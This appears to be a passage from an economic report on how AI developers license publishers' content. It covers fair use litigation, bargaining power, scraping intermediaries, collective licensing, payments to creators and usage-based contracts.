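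*OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that by November 2026, publishers asserting rights in 10.8 million works were waiting for a fair use ruling in the case against OpenAI. Internal messages that became public in September had helped the publishers. In them, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, called AI products "largely substitutive" for publishers' work, which is relevant to whether those products harm the market for that work.

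Davies and Guaglione (2026), in *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense*, suggest that this evidence could strengthen publishers in licensing talks. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case*, cautions that publishers' general position still depends on the court. In the example, such evidence raises the publisher's chance of winning, and therefore both sides' limits, before any ruling.

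### Why developers pay little or nothing

Developers mainly argue that they don't need a license. Ehsan reports, citing media executives, that until August 2026 Anthropic believed fair use covered its use of publishers' content and had no plans to pay for it. The US Department of Justice has also told the court in the *Times* case that training AI models on publishers' content is fair use. Pachal (2026) points out in *Publishers finally have AI buyers but no say in the price* that few companies want to build a system to pay for something a court might soon declare free.

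Another reason is that much of the content is replaceable. Pachal cites the media analyst Brian Morrissey, who argues that even the world's best enchilada recipe gives its publisher little bargaining power, because an AI system needs only one enchilada recipe. If that publisher refuses to sell, the developer can buy a similar recipe from another. Freepik's low price of 2 to 4 cents per image is consistent with this, since an AI company can choose among many large collections of stock images.

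Pachal thinks replaceability is only part of the explanation. Companies such as Exa, Parallel and Tavily scrape websites and sell the results to AI developers, advertising agencies and investment firms. He cites an estimate of about $1 billion for this business. So buyers pay for access to published content, but publishers don't receive most of the money. The $1 billion overstates what the articles are worth, because customers also pay for the work of finding and organizing them.

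Publishers complain that buyers set the price. Robert Thomson, the chief executive of News Corp, describes the choice facing AI companies as "compensation over confiscation." Scraping weakens publishers because a seller's reservation price depends on the losses that the sale itself would cause. If licensing its articles to a chatbot developer would lose a newspaper some readers, the newspaper should want at least enough money to make up for them. But if the developer will use the articles anyway, the newspaper loses the same readers with or without a contract, so the loss doesn't raise its reservation price and even a small payment is better than none.

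Kelly describes licensing income as "gravy, highly profitable" because the publisher has already paid for the articles. This makes a license attractive to a publisher at almost any price, which doesn't help the publisher bargain.

### Large sellers, small sellers and people without a seat

A credible lawsuit requires money. According to Ehsan, *The New York Times* has recorded $4 million in AI-related litigation costs. Suppose the publisher in the example were a local newspaper that could win at most 0.6 instead of 12. Even a certain victory wouldn't cover its legal costs of 1, so it wouldn't sue, and the developer would have no legal reason to pay it anything.

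Kelly says that large publishers have lawyers and that small ones mostly want AI systems to help people discover them, while mid-sized publishers have neither advantage. Buyers are also concentrated. OpenAI is the recipient in 24 of Jia and colleagues' 73 entries, so a publisher that does not reach a deal with OpenAI has few other buyers of that size.

Small publishers can avoid some of these problems by negotiating together. *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model* (Guaglione, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Yahoo became the first customer of the Internet Licensing Collective, which offers to pay publishers for content used in AI search. According to a summary by Deck (2026) under the same title, a publisher's share depends on how much of its content the AI product uses and whether the product credits the publisher. As in Agarwal and colleagues'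 marketplace, a formula divides the money. A member that thinks its articles are worth more can leave, but it can't negotiate its own price.

The people who created the data are usually absent from the negotiations. Of Oderinwale and Kazlauskas's 24 main entries, only seven include payments to the creators. Google pays Reddit about $60 million a year for posts written by Reddit's users, but Reddit had already obtained the right to reuse those posts through its terms of service. In models such as *Share*, each data supplier decides how much to provide at the going price. Reddit's users made no such decision about the sale to Google, and their reservation prices had no direct effect on it.

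*Le Monde* is an exception. Its journalists receive 25% of the revenue from its AI agreements, which Oderinwale and Kazlauskas attribute to union pressure. But a promise to share revenue doesn't guarantee income. Jia and colleagues found six deals that share revenue with creators or publishers, including one between the AI company ProRata and more than 500 news publishers. As far as Kelly knows, ProRata hasn't paid its publishers yet.

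### From training rights to continuing access

In 2024, the vast majority of announced deals included the right to train AI models. Kelly estimates that training is now the main emphasis in only 40% to 50% of deals. More contracts now let an AI product look up current articles to answer questions. The Associated Press followed this pattern, selling an archive in 2023, a live feed in 2025, and election-night polling data in 2026.

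A publisher is in a stronger position selling continuing access than selling an archive. It can't easily take back old articles once a developer has trained a model on them, but it can stop supplying new ones. The developer therefore has a reason to keep paying, much as subscribers do in Liu and colleagues' model. The Department of Justice's support for developers is also weaker for continuing access. It conceded that an AI answer that reconstructs and distributes an original work may not qualify as "transformative", one of the main tests of fair use.

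Anthropic had relied on fair use but paid for polling data on election night, perhaps partly because a developer that wants reliable figures within minutes may prefer a direct feed to scraping, even if scraping is legal. Neither Anthropic nor the seller disclosed the contract's price or length, so outsiders can't tell whether it was a single purchase or the start of regular payments.

Scraping remains an alternative even for current articles. Pachal cites a DataDome report which found that scraping rose 185% in a year. DataDome sells protection against bots, so it benefits from concern about scraping, but if the figure is even roughly right, many developers and intermediaries can still get recent content without asking.

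The newer contracts also differ in how they set payment. People Inc. describes its agreement with Meta as "all-you-can-eat", with a flat fee for access. If Meta's products draw on the articles ten times as often, People Inc. earns nothing extra during the contract. The British publisher Reach has a usage-based agreement with Amazon, so its income can grow with demand. But Amazon's systems handle the use of the articles, so Reach may have to rely on Amazon's count.

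Some sellers want customers as much as money. Under Yelp's agreement with OpenAI, ChatGPT's answers include a button for requesting a quote, so someone looking for a plumber can become a sales lead for Yelp. Kelly expects *The New York Times* to settle with OpenAI on similar terms that let the newspaper sell subscriptions, games and recipes inside the answers. A seller that expects valuable leads might accept a low fee or none, so even a published fee would be a poor measure of what it thinks its data is worth.
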